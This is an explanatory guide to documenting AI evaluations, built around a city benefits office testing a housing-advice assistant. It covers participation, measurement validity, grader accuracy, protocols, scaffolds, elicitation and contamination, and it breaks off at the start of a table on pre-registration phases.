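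The refusals are probably the most informative part of the record. If a report lists five groups and no refusals, either everyone wanted the same thing or the evaluators didn't ask for much.

Even a good record of participants' concerns can have no effect on later evaluations. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that findings from participatory work often become qualitative reports rather than tests that a team can rerun on later versions. It proposes tying each community concern to a versioned check. If caseworkers worry about deadlines, for example, the office could keep a fixed set of deadline questions and run them each time the supplier updates the model.

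### TEVV-Athlon: building a test from objectives

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft, released on 7 August 2026, derives an assessment from an organisation's own objectives in four stages (Marks, 2026, *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*). The organisation first states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them. Second, it defines what to measure and constructs the assessment. Third, it applies the assessment to the system and takes the measurements. Finally, it synthesises and interrogates the results to support a decision.

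NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts of interest. For the office, the 400-question test might be one event and a supervised week at the enquiry desk another. Both would produce data on the accuracy of advice.

Marks, a compliance consultant, reports that the draft warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure can stop being good once people treat it as a target. If the office paid its supplier a bonus for reaching 85%, the supplier would have a reason to tune the assistant to the test. NIST therefore recommends several complementary methods, including testing in real conditions. Marks worries that organisations will turn the framework into a checklist, and he suggests that readers ask what an evaluation left untested before they rely on it.

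The framework starts from what the organisation wants, which may not be what the people it serves want. The office would need to involve residents and caseworkers at the first stage, because by the last stage they could only comment on answers to questions that someone else had chosen.

### What studies of participation have found

Research on participation in AI evaluation is recent, and the studies are small. Kim and colleagues tried their method on two real systems. They interviewed four people who had worked on a tool for tagging business documents and seven involved in a public agency's housing allocation tool. They also asked six experts for their views on the method. A designer of the tagging tool said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for" because it had not consulted the intended users properly at the start. Users responded badly to the tool in testing,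 and the company never deployed it.

In the housing project, one member of staff wanted to know how the model eventually affected people but had no way to find out. None of the seven interviewees was in need of housing, even though Kim and colleagues list affected communities as a required role. They acknowledge this gap and suggest interviewing those communities in future work.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) involved affected people much earlier. The researchers held hour-long online workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with current and former residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. For two of its own objects, such as a guide cane or a racing snake boat, each community helped to define what makes an AI-generated image appropriate. The researchers turned these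 definitions into scoring rubrics and had an AI model apply them to images.

The rubrics drew on people's experience of living with the objects. But the researchers found several limitations in the AI judges, so the scores may not reflect what a community contributes to a definition. They chose these communities because members of the research team belonged to them, and they treated participants as experts on their own lives, not as representatives of everyone like them. An evaluation report should likewise avoid presenting the views of a dozen residents as those of everyone like them.

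Other researchers have involved people at different stages. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 participants created their own fairness criteria for a credit rating system. In *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), young people helped validate AI-based measures of student talk that researchers had already built. People who join at that stage can still say that a measure is wrong, but the researchers have already decided what is worth measuring.

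This work shows that people without technical training can help define what an evaluation measures, but it is much weaker evidence that their help leads to better decisions. A stronger study would give two teams the same system, have only one consult the people affected, and later check which team had found more of the problems that appeared in use.

### Can consultation be token, or captured by whoever pays?

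Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", about American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, classes consultation as a form of tokenism when it comes with no assurance that anybody will act on what people say. The same could happen with AI if the office signed the contract, then invited three friendly residents to a one-hour meeting and wrote "we consulted the community" in its report. Kim and colleagues raise a similar concern, that organisations may use evaluations for "performative compliance".

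A public record of refusals is a partial answer, because it lets readers see whether the meeting changed anything but doesn't stop an organisation from inviting only people who will agree with it. The office could go further and give participants control over part of the evaluation or the report. For example, the tenants' advice group could choose 50 of the 400 questions or attach a page of its own comments to the report. The page of comments would take almost no effort to include, and it would be awkward for the office to refuse.

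Capture by the payer is harder to deal with. Carro and colleagues point out that commercial developers have a strong incentive to pick the benchmarks, comparisons and metrics that make their systems look good. Consultation could make this worse if the payer also chooses whom to consult, since an objective that suits the payer would then appear to have public support. It is reasonable for the payer to say what decision it faces, but less so for the payer alone to decide what counts as failure. The report should disclose who paid and who decided what counts as failure.

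Too many demands could also put organisations off evaluation. One expert whom Kim and colleagues interviewed could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol is a poor fit for very short deadlines and well-established routine tests. In such cases, a report that names the decision and admits that nobody outside the team had a say is more useful than one that describes a token meeting.

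### The benefits office's entry

The office could write its objectives entry as follows, and date it before the assistant answers the first question.

> The office must decide whether the assistant may answer housing enquiries without a caseworker checking each reply. It will decide separately for routine and complex enquiries. The test measures the share of answers that pass, and the office will stop checking replies in either group only if the whole 95% confidence interval for that group's pass rate lies above 85%. The head of service chose 85%. Residents wanted 95% and the finance team proposed 80%. The office has no figure for its own staff's accuracy, so it cannot say whether 85% would improve on the present service. The office invited 60 residents, drawn at random from last year's enquirers, and 12 took part. Six caseworkers, a tenants' advice group and the supplier also gave their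 views. The office sent the invitations by email, so it did not hear from residents who are not online.

A table can then show what happened to each request.

| Who asked | Request | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | Fail any answer with a wrong or missing deadline | Yes: a missed deadline can end a claim |
| Residents | Set the threshold at 95% | No: checking nearly every reply would prolong the wait for an answer |
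| Caseworkers | Report complex enquiries separately | Yes: the office may treat them differently |
| Caseworkers | Test whether the assistant passes difficult cases to a person | Later: single written questions cannot show this, so a supervised pilot will |
| Tenants' advice group | Test languages other than English | Not yet: the assistant will stay in English until the office has tested others |
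| Supplier | Judge the assistant on one overall pass rate | No: good routine results could hide poor complex ones |

According to the grader's marks, the assistant meets the threshold for routine enquiries, with a pass rate of 90% and an interval starting at about 86%. Its pass rate on complex enquiries is 62%, well short of the threshold, so caseworkers will keep checking those replies. The office doesn't need the 83% figure for either decision.

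## How should a report define what it measured?

The benefits office has promised to report the share of answers that pass, but it hasn't yet defined a pass. Two careful teams could mark the same 400 answers and report different figures because they understood "accurate" differently. Suppose 24 of the 68 failed answers contained only true statements but left out a deadline. A team that counted those as accurate would report 356 passes, or 89%, instead of 83%.

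### From a broad concept to a reported number

Political scientists have the same trouble measuring concepts such as democracy. In 2001, Robert Adcock and David Collier complained that their colleagues paid too little attention to whether measurements reflected the concepts they were meant to capture. They proposed a four-level framework, which *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) applies to AI.

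The framework starts from the background concept, the broad set of meanings people attach to a term. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, which usually includes an explicit definition. They then build measurement instruments, such as scoring rules and guidelines for human graders, and use them to produce the measurements. A mismatch between any level and the next makes the measurements less valid.

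Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with text that demeans social groups. The evaluators first choose which groups to cover, such as women and people over 40, and a definition of demeaning text. The definition can still be read in many ways, so they draw on fields such as social psychology for patterns that a marker could recognise, including comparisons of a group to an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output. Trained markers count the occurrences, and the sum of the counts is the measurement.

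The office could document its own chain like this:

| Link | What the report should record | The office's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | The meanings considered, including those left out | Accurate advice is true and complete. The test leaves out tone, ease of reading and whether residents went on to receive support. |
| Precise definition | Wording that two people could apply to the same answer | Everything the answer states is correct under the housing rules in force on the test date, and it includes every deadline and step the resident needs. |
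| Observable variables | What the marker looks for | Wrong or missing deadlines, other false statements, and missing steps |
| Scoring rule | How the variables combine into a mark, and who or what applies the rule | An answer passes only if all three counts are zero. A language model marks every answer. |
| Reported number | How the marks combine, and for which population | The share of answers that pass, separately for routine and complex written enquiries in English |

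A report should state its scoring rule and explain why it was chosen. If the office gave equal marks for the three checks, an answer with a wrong deadline could still earn two-thirds of the marks, although the office had agreed with residents that it should fail. Wallach and colleagues use the term structural validity for how well the method of combining indicators fits the concept. Simple mistakes can also reduce structural validity, as in their example of an audit that finds a bug leaving an indicator out of the total.

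The office also has to define "complex", since it reports routine and complex enquiries separately. It could call an enquiry complex if the answer depends on more than one housing rule, and have caseworkers sort the enquiries before the assistant receives them. If staff sorted them afterwards, they could reclassify 20 failed routine enquiries as complex. The routine pass rate would then rise from 90% to 96% (270 of 280), even though the assistant had not improved.

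For the last link, *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a useful template, in which a report states the amount of a concept in a population of instances. The office measures the share (amount) of accurate advice (concept) in the assistant's answers (instances) to written housing enquiries like last year's (population). Writing this out makes it clear that the result doesn't cover telephone calls.

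### When the test misses the definition

NIST gives the example of an organisation that judges a system's security by testing only the model. The fault is in the link between the concept, security, and the observable variables, which leave out the infrastructure around the model. The office's assistant, for example, could refuse every request for another resident's details while the supplier kept the chat logs on an unprotected server.

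The organisation could fix this by testing the rest of the system. If it can't, it could keep the results and narrow the claim, for instance to "the model's resistance to requests for personal data".

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, build their framework around this second kind of repair. They distinguish a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. For example, if an AI system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can meet a criterion such as answering linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence of human-expert-level mathematical reasoning, a construct with many parts that the Olympiad doesn't test.

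Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a measurement shouldn't be thrown out just because it fails to support the most ambitious claim. The office's records are enough to show that the grader passed 90% of 300 routine answers. To claim that the assistant gives accurate advice on routine enquiries, the office also needs evidence that the sample is representative and the grader is reliable. To claim that residents can safely depend on the assistant, it would need to know what happens in real conversations and what residents do next. The report should state which of these claims it makes, because readers will otherwise tend to assume the last one.

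Fairness research provides an early example of tests built on loose definitions. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published a study of pitfalls in fairness benchmark datasets, which Wallach and colleagues draw on. Two widely used benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, defined stereotypes only in general terms and didn't explain how to recognise one in practice, so the crowdworkers who helped create them had to rely on their own understanding. Some might have counted a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while others might not have, which makes it unclear what a model's score on either benchmark measures.

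### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Loose definitions are common well beyond fairness. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then examined how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

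About 78% of the papers defined the concept they were measuring, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Around 12% took all their test items from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27% took some of them from such datasets. Just over half (53%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended concept.

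Test items chosen for convenience can distort a measurement in ways that are hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles large numbers. The office's enquiries were also convenient because they were already on file. If they all came through a web form, they probably under-represent people who struggle to describe their problem in writing.

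These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is moderate agreement, so a gap of a few points between two findings means little. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Still, Bean and colleagues found a weakness in nearly every paper, and moderate disagreement about categories is unlikely to explain that.

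A review of papers can show that evidence of validity is missing, but not whether the benchmarks fail in practice. To test this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They reasoned that two benchmarks of the same concept should rank the models similarly, and that benchmarks of different concepts should agree less. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with answer formats.

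Safety benchmarks often failed the first part of this check. Among benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests or of detecting unsafe content, many pairs ranked the models in unrelated or opposite orders. Because a concept such as bias may have several parts that don't rise and fall together, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. A buyer who reads that a model "scored well on bias" still needs to know which benchmark the developer used.

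Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities. General ability could also be driving both sets of scores, and the analysis doesn't remove its effect.

The clearest individual case is BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

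Few evaluators can run 53 models to check one test, and the office can't. But it can do the error analysis that Bean and colleagues recommend, reading the failures to see whether they reflect the concept the test is meant to measure. If many of the 68 failed answers are correct but oddly worded, the test is partly measuring wording.

### Documenting the grader

Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than what it tests. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they could predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models from whether both used a language model as judge. Once they accounted for this, knowing that two benchmarks tested the same concept did not improve the prediction. A reader who doesn't know how the grader works may therefore be missing the main influence on the score.

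Bordes and colleagues, who designed the Eval Factsheets questionnaire, call the choice of judge one of the most consequential decisions in an evaluation. Human experts give authoritative marks but are slow and expensive. Crowdworkers are easier to find but may miss subtle errors. Automatic comparison with a reference answer is cheap and repeatable, but it is suitable only when matching the reference is what makes an answer good. Papers often don't document their choice of judge, which makes their results hard to reproduce.

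The report should print the whole rubric, including borderline answers and how the grader should treat them. It should name the grader model and its exact version, because an update to the grader could change the marks even if the assistant stayed the same. It should also list what the grader could see. A grader needs the city's housing rules to check a deadline; without them, it can only judge whether the deadline sounds plausible. If the grader and the assistant use the same underlying model, the report should disclose this, since they may make the same mistakes. The report should include the grader's prompt and settings with the rest of the procedure.

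Readers then need to know how well the grader agrees with people. The office's entry could read:

> Two caseworkers marked a random sample of 200 of the 400 answers without seeing the grader's marks. They used the same rubric and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 156 answers right and 44 wrong. The grader passed 153 of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones.

The grader and the caseworkers agreed on 184 of the 200 answers, or 92%. Reporting only this figure would be misleading, because most of the answers were right and a grader could agree on most of them while still being poor at catching mistakes. This grader passed 98% of the right answers but also 30% of the wrong ones, and a wrong answer could lead to a resident losing their home.

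The office can use these two rates to correct its headline figure. Let p be the share of all answers that are truly right, meaning right in the caseworkers' judgement. The grader's passes consist of 98% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones:

0.83 = 0.98p + 0.30(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (0.83 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30) ≈ 0.78

About 312 of the 400 answers (78%) were right. The grader passed roughly 306 of these and 26 of the 88 wrong answers, for a total of 332 passes. Epidemiologists have long used the same correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

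The correction lowers the routine pass rate slightly, from 90% to 88%, and the complex rate much more, from 62% to 47%, because a lenient grader wrongly passes more answers when more of them are wrong. Even the small change affects the office's decision. Its rule was to stop checking routine replies only if the whole confidence interval lay above 85%. The correction moves the lower end of that interval from about 86% to about 82%, so caseworkers should keep checking the routine replies too.

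The formula assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. The office can't be sure of this, because the caseworkers found only 26 wrong answers among the complex enquiries they marked. If the grader passed 40% of wrong complex answers, the corrected complex rate would be 38%. The 30% is itself an estimate from 44 wrong answers, which makes every corrected figure less certain.

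For this first test, the correction adds little to the caseworkers' own marks, since 156 of 200 is also 78%. It is more useful if the office reruns the test after an update and can't spare caseworkers to mark the new answers. Even then, staff should check a few dozen answers by hand, because the updated version may make mistakes that the grader is worse at catching.

Longer automated pipelines need a check at each stage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a model of how validity problems compound in such pipelines. Suppose one program extracts the deadline from an answer correctly 95% of the time, and a second judges the extracted deadline correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, both steps are right only about 90% of the time. An evaluator who validated only the second program would miss the extraction errors, which are about half of the total.

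### NIST's measurement trees

Some concepts have too many parts to measure with a single pass rate. In a pilot of its ARIA programme, NIST tried a way of combining the parts while keeping them visible. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. NIST tested them with scripted prompts ("model testing"), with people who tried to make the applications break their rules ("red teaming"), and with people who used them as they might in ordinary life ("field testing").

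NIST summarised the results in measurement trees, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines mathematically. The individual data points sit at the bottom, and each node above them summarises the nodes beneath it by a stated rule. In the pilot, the data points were single questionnaire answers from users and single judgements from trained annotators. The next level up summarised the responses to each question. Higher levels combined the questions, then the views of annotators and users, then the three kinds of testing. The score at the top ran from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the application was not valid and reliable.

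The rule at the top was to take the highest of the three testing scores. The table shows the results for three applications, with an average added for comparison.

| Task | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Top score (highest) | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| Television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
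| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

The meal planner's overall score would have been about a third lower if NIST had averaged the scores instead of taking the highest. Taking the highest makes sense when good results elsewhere shouldn't hide a serious weakness in one setting, but it also lets the least reliable evidence determine the result. The 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted prompts, and NIST's full pilot report (2025) lists only eight of them for meal planning. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores came from small samples and carried through to the top of the tree. Readers can trace this quickly if they have the tree, but not from the 6.30 alone.

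The trees don't yet include a measure of uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues use them to describe applications rather than rank them. A tree's design also affects the score, and evaluators need some expertise to choose it well.

In the pilot, NIST carefully defined a broken rule, or "guardrail violation", to include both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content. An application that refused to discuss television at all would therefore fail. But NIST matched its questions to the concept it wanted to measure only after testing had finished, which makes it easier to end up measuring whatever the questions happened to cover. NIST plans to do this matching at the design stage in future. In September 2026, it published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* that sets out the components of such an evaluation.

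Human judgements in the pilot needed to be documented as much as any automated grader's. In 111 of their 741 initial judgements about guardrail violations, annotators couldn't determine whether a violation had occurred. A report that dropped these cases without saying so would make violations look easier to observe than they were.

### Should evaluators split up a concept that resists measurement?

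Evaluators can split an abstract concept such as satisfaction into metrics that software can count, instead of surveying users about it. Suppose the office splits satisfaction into the length of each conversation, the number of times a resident rephrases a question, and whether the resident asks for a person. These metrics are easy to collect, and they are reliable because anyone who recounts them from the same logs will get the same numbers. But their validity is doubtful, because a short conversation could mean that the resident got an answer or gave up. Adding more metrics may help, but the office would still be guessing how they relate to satisfaction.

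A survey lets residents weigh things that the office never thought to count, but it is likely to be less reliable. Two residents with the same experience may choose different points on the scale, and one resident may answer differently a week later. NIST warns that validity can also suffer. For example, a resident may give the assistant a low rating because it correctly told them that they don't qualify for support.

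Wallach and colleagues' criticism of the stereotype benchmarks suggests a stronger objection to surveys. If evaluators leave a concept undefined, each respondent has to supply a definition, and nobody knows which ones went into the average. This is a serious problem for accuracy or stereotyping, where the evaluators want everyone to apply the same standard. It matters much less for satisfaction, because the office wants to know about the resident's own standard.

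It therefore seems sensible to leave a concept abstract when the respondents are the best authority on it, and to break it into parts when they aren't. Residents know whether they understood an answer and felt able to act on it, but most can't know whether the deadline in it was correct, so a survey question about accuracy would mainly measure how convincing the assistant sounded.

The ARIA pilot suggests that neither method consistently gives higher risk scores. In field testing of the television application, users' responses produced a risk score of 5.00 and annotators' labels produced 3.58. For the meal planner, users' responses produced 2.03 and annotators' labels 3.56. There were only 19 field testers, so these gaps may be partly due to chance. But if NIST had used only one method, it would not have known there was a disagreement to investigate.

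The office could run a short survey alongside its accuracy test and report the two results separately. To check the survey's reliability, the office could show some residents the same answers again a week later and compare their ratings. To check its validity, the office could see whether residents who gave low ratings were more likely to contact it again about the same problem. If they weren't, the office should report the ratings as residents' opinions of the assistant, not as evidence that the assistant had solved their problems.

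## What should a report say about how the evaluation was carried out?

Two teams could give the benefits office's assistant the same 400 questions, mark the answers with the same rubric and still report very different pass rates. One team might let the assistant finish every answer, while the other cuts each answer off after 50 words. If the assistant tends to give deadlines near the end of its answers, the second team would record failures for missing deadlines that residents would see in the full answers.

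Decisions like this make up the evaluation protocol, the full set of operations in an evaluation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured how much a length limit alone can matter. Verma gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answers.

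| Maximum length | Answers cut off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 tokens | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 tokens | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 tokens | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Nobody would believe the 0.08%, but the 52% at 256 tokens is more likely to mislead because it is a plausible score for a mediocre model. A reader could spot the problem only if the report gave the token limit and the share of answers that reached it. Verma recommends reporting both, along with the typical length of the answers and the rule that determined when the model stopped.

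### The system and its settings

McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM reporting standard, like ISED, calls for the exact version of the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to name the company that ran the model for them, because providers may offer nominally the same model with a shorter context window or lower numerical precision.

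Even the program that runs the model, called the inference engine, can change the score. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who ran one model in five engines with the same prompts, precision and hardware. Its GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 percentage points. Yet among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine. The office can't see which engine its supplier uses, but it can ask and report the answer.

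Another common setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Desai and colleagues set it to 1.0 for every model, partly because several of the models allowed no other value. They also saved the settings, the system prompt and the start and end times with the results of each run. Reporting these details takes little space and saves careful readers from having to ask the evaluators for them.

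### Choosing questions and wording prompts

A report should describe the pool of possible questions, how evaluators drew from it and any questions they removed first. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built 1,000-question tests by four methods, including random sampling, balancing by subject and copying the mix of another popular test, and repeated this 100 times. The mix of questions shifted the models' scores and sometimes changed which of two models scored higher. If the office's staff had picked 400 enquiries that "looked typical", they could have favoured the assistant without meaning to.

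Evidence on how much prompt wording affects scores is more mixed. In *Augur* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge product and policy decisions, one model scored 0% with a generic prompt and 73% with the prompt used in the finished product. The test had only 11 cases, so the difference is eight answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, found a much smaller effect across 15 models. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models.

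These results are compatible. *Augur* required one of five set verdicts, and with the generic prompt the models often gave verdicts that weren't on the list. Wording probably matters most when the scoring accepts only a narrow form of answer. The office's grader reads ordinary prose, so its results are likely to be less sensitive to wording. But the German benchmark also had many models with nearly equal scores, so a small shift was enough to change their ranking.

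The form of a question can matter as much as its wording. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, scores were 4.8 points higher on the bias benchmark BBQ and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores were 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test. Gringras scored the two forms by different methods, so these gaps reflect the whole protocol and don't mean the models became safer or less knowledgeable.

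### Tools and agent software

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and turns its text into actions.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 tasks for general assistants, with three attempts at each task. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by as much as 28 points, but that of GPT-5.5 by only 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but on the harder tasks Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's weaker models did. One scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools.

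Other comparisons also show that a model's scores can differ between scaffolds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 customer-service tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. A buyer who compared the lower figure with a rival's best result would be comparing scaffolds as well as models.

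The effect isn't always large. In the main part of the study by Gringras, with 60,112 scored answers from six models, two of the three scaffolds lowered average safety scores by less than a point. The third, which split each question into parts for several copies of the model and usually dropped the answer options, lowered them by 7.3 points. Its effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

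Evaluators need to decide early whether their target is the model or the complete system. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) rated the reliability of rankings from 22 agent benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that nothing irrelevant affects the ranking. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while those of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

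Their formula also shows why a longer test may not help. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, in simplified notation:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks better, S is the corresponding variance for scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks reduces T/t and R/(t × s) but does not change S/s. If M and S are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

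The office is buying a complete assistant, so it should test the assistant as residents will use it and state in the report that it evaluated the whole product. It shouldn't cite the results to another city as evidence that the underlying model is good at housing advice.

### Should every model get the same set-up?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes how answers are scored from how they are generated. Every model's answers should always be scored the same way, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect different scoring. Whether the answers should also be generated the same way depends on the question.

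Evaluators should hold generation constant when they want to know how models perform under the same conditions. For example, a company that can't easily change its prompt might test three models with it. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares models this way, using a shared set of prompts not tuned to any benchmark. The results may understate what a model could do with a better-suited prompt.

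When evaluators want to know what a model can do, they should tune the set-up to each model. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack learns little if the model misunderstands the prompt. This tuning is part of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best or most typical performance before measuring it. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

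A comparison is unfair if one model gets more tuning than another. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on the scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. METR disclosed this, so readers can allow for it. A report should say how long people spent on each model, what they tried, what they discarded and why they settled on the final version. If the office were choosing between two suppliers, it could give each ten days for tuning and the same practice enquiries.

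The practice questions have to be separate from the final ones. If staff tried 20 sets of instructions on the 400 questions and kept the best, its score would partly reflect luck. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it says the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages. The office has thousands of old enquiries, so staff can practise on others and keep all 400 for the final test.

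The same record should include the computing budget. Many models can spend extra tokens reasoning before they answer, which usually improves their results but costs more. When Verma turned on reasoning but kept a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them for reasoning, wrote no answers and scored 8.4%. The record should also include the number of attempts allowed. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has about a 99% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts (1 − 0.4⁵), but only the 60% is relevant to a resident who asks once.

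Unlike attempts, trials repeat the whole measurement to see how much the results vary. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of runs, and a report should give it even if there was only one. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeats. Verma found that changing one component inside a single engine altered the text of 39–55% of answers.

### Exclusions, reruns and debugging

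Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, such as a lost connection. Evaluators can count these runs as wrong answers, leave them out or repeat them, and the choice can change the conclusion.

Starace completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs. The shortfall was mainly due to a software fault that hit some of Anthropic's models when they used the two more structured scaffolds. Counting failed runs as wrong gave Opus a gap between its best and worst scaffolds of 14 points on the harder tasks and 13 on the easier ones. Excluding the runs with the fault changed those gaps to 28 and 3 points. Starace reported both sets of results. Neither rule is obviously wrong, and a report that gave only one set could have made the scaffold look either crucial or almost irrelevant.

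The study also had a sensible rule for reruns. Its software repeated runs that had not finished cleanly but never repeated a run because its answer was wrong. Without such a rule, the office could ask the assistant again about the 68 questions it had failed. If half the new answers passed, the pass rate would rise from 83% to 91.5% only because the assistant had a second chance at those questions.

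An exclusion rule is most convincing when evaluators set it in advance and apply it to every system. Desai and colleagues dropped a model's score on a benchmark if more than 75% of its answers were unscorable. Because they stated the threshold, readers can judge whether it is too generous.

Debugging is harder to report because it happens in small steps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with short runs, comparing the results with published scores and recording every fault, its effect and any repair. People look harder for faults when a result disappoints them. If the office had expected 85% and got 60%, staff would probably have checked everything, but at 95% they might have checked much less. The report should therefore list what staff checked before and after they saw the score.

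Evaluators also need to read transcripts, the full records of what the model received and wrote. An average score can't show whether a model refused to answer, misread an instruction or put the right answer in the wrong format. The report should state how many transcripts people read, how they chose them and what they found. If a program did most of the reading, the report should also state how often people agreed with it.

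### Had the model seen the questions before?

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can raise scores on a public benchmark without any improvement on new questions. Evaluators can keep questions private, write new ones or ask the developer what data it used for training. A report should state which of these they did, or that they did not check for contamination.

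Test material can also reach a model through the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions a finding that one official scaffold for a customer-service benchmark gave the model examples, with solutions, that overlapped with the test. A model may also have an advantage with a scaffold that its developer used in training. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a study in which researchers built their own minimal scaffold to be sure that none of the models had trained with it.

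A customer-service study by Shi and colleagues (2024), which Carro and colleagues use as an example, raises a similar concern. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help expand a set of real questions and answers, then tested systems built on those models. The paper reports no check for contamination. The office's main risk is that the supplier may have used last year's enquiries to set up the assistant.

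### PREP-Eval's six phases

If evaluators write all this down only after the test, readers can't tell which decisions came before the results. With pre-registration, evaluators deposit a time-stamped plan before they collect data, so readers can later compare it with the report. PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, builds pre-registration into six phases.

| Phase | What evaluators do | The benefits office |
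|---|---|---|
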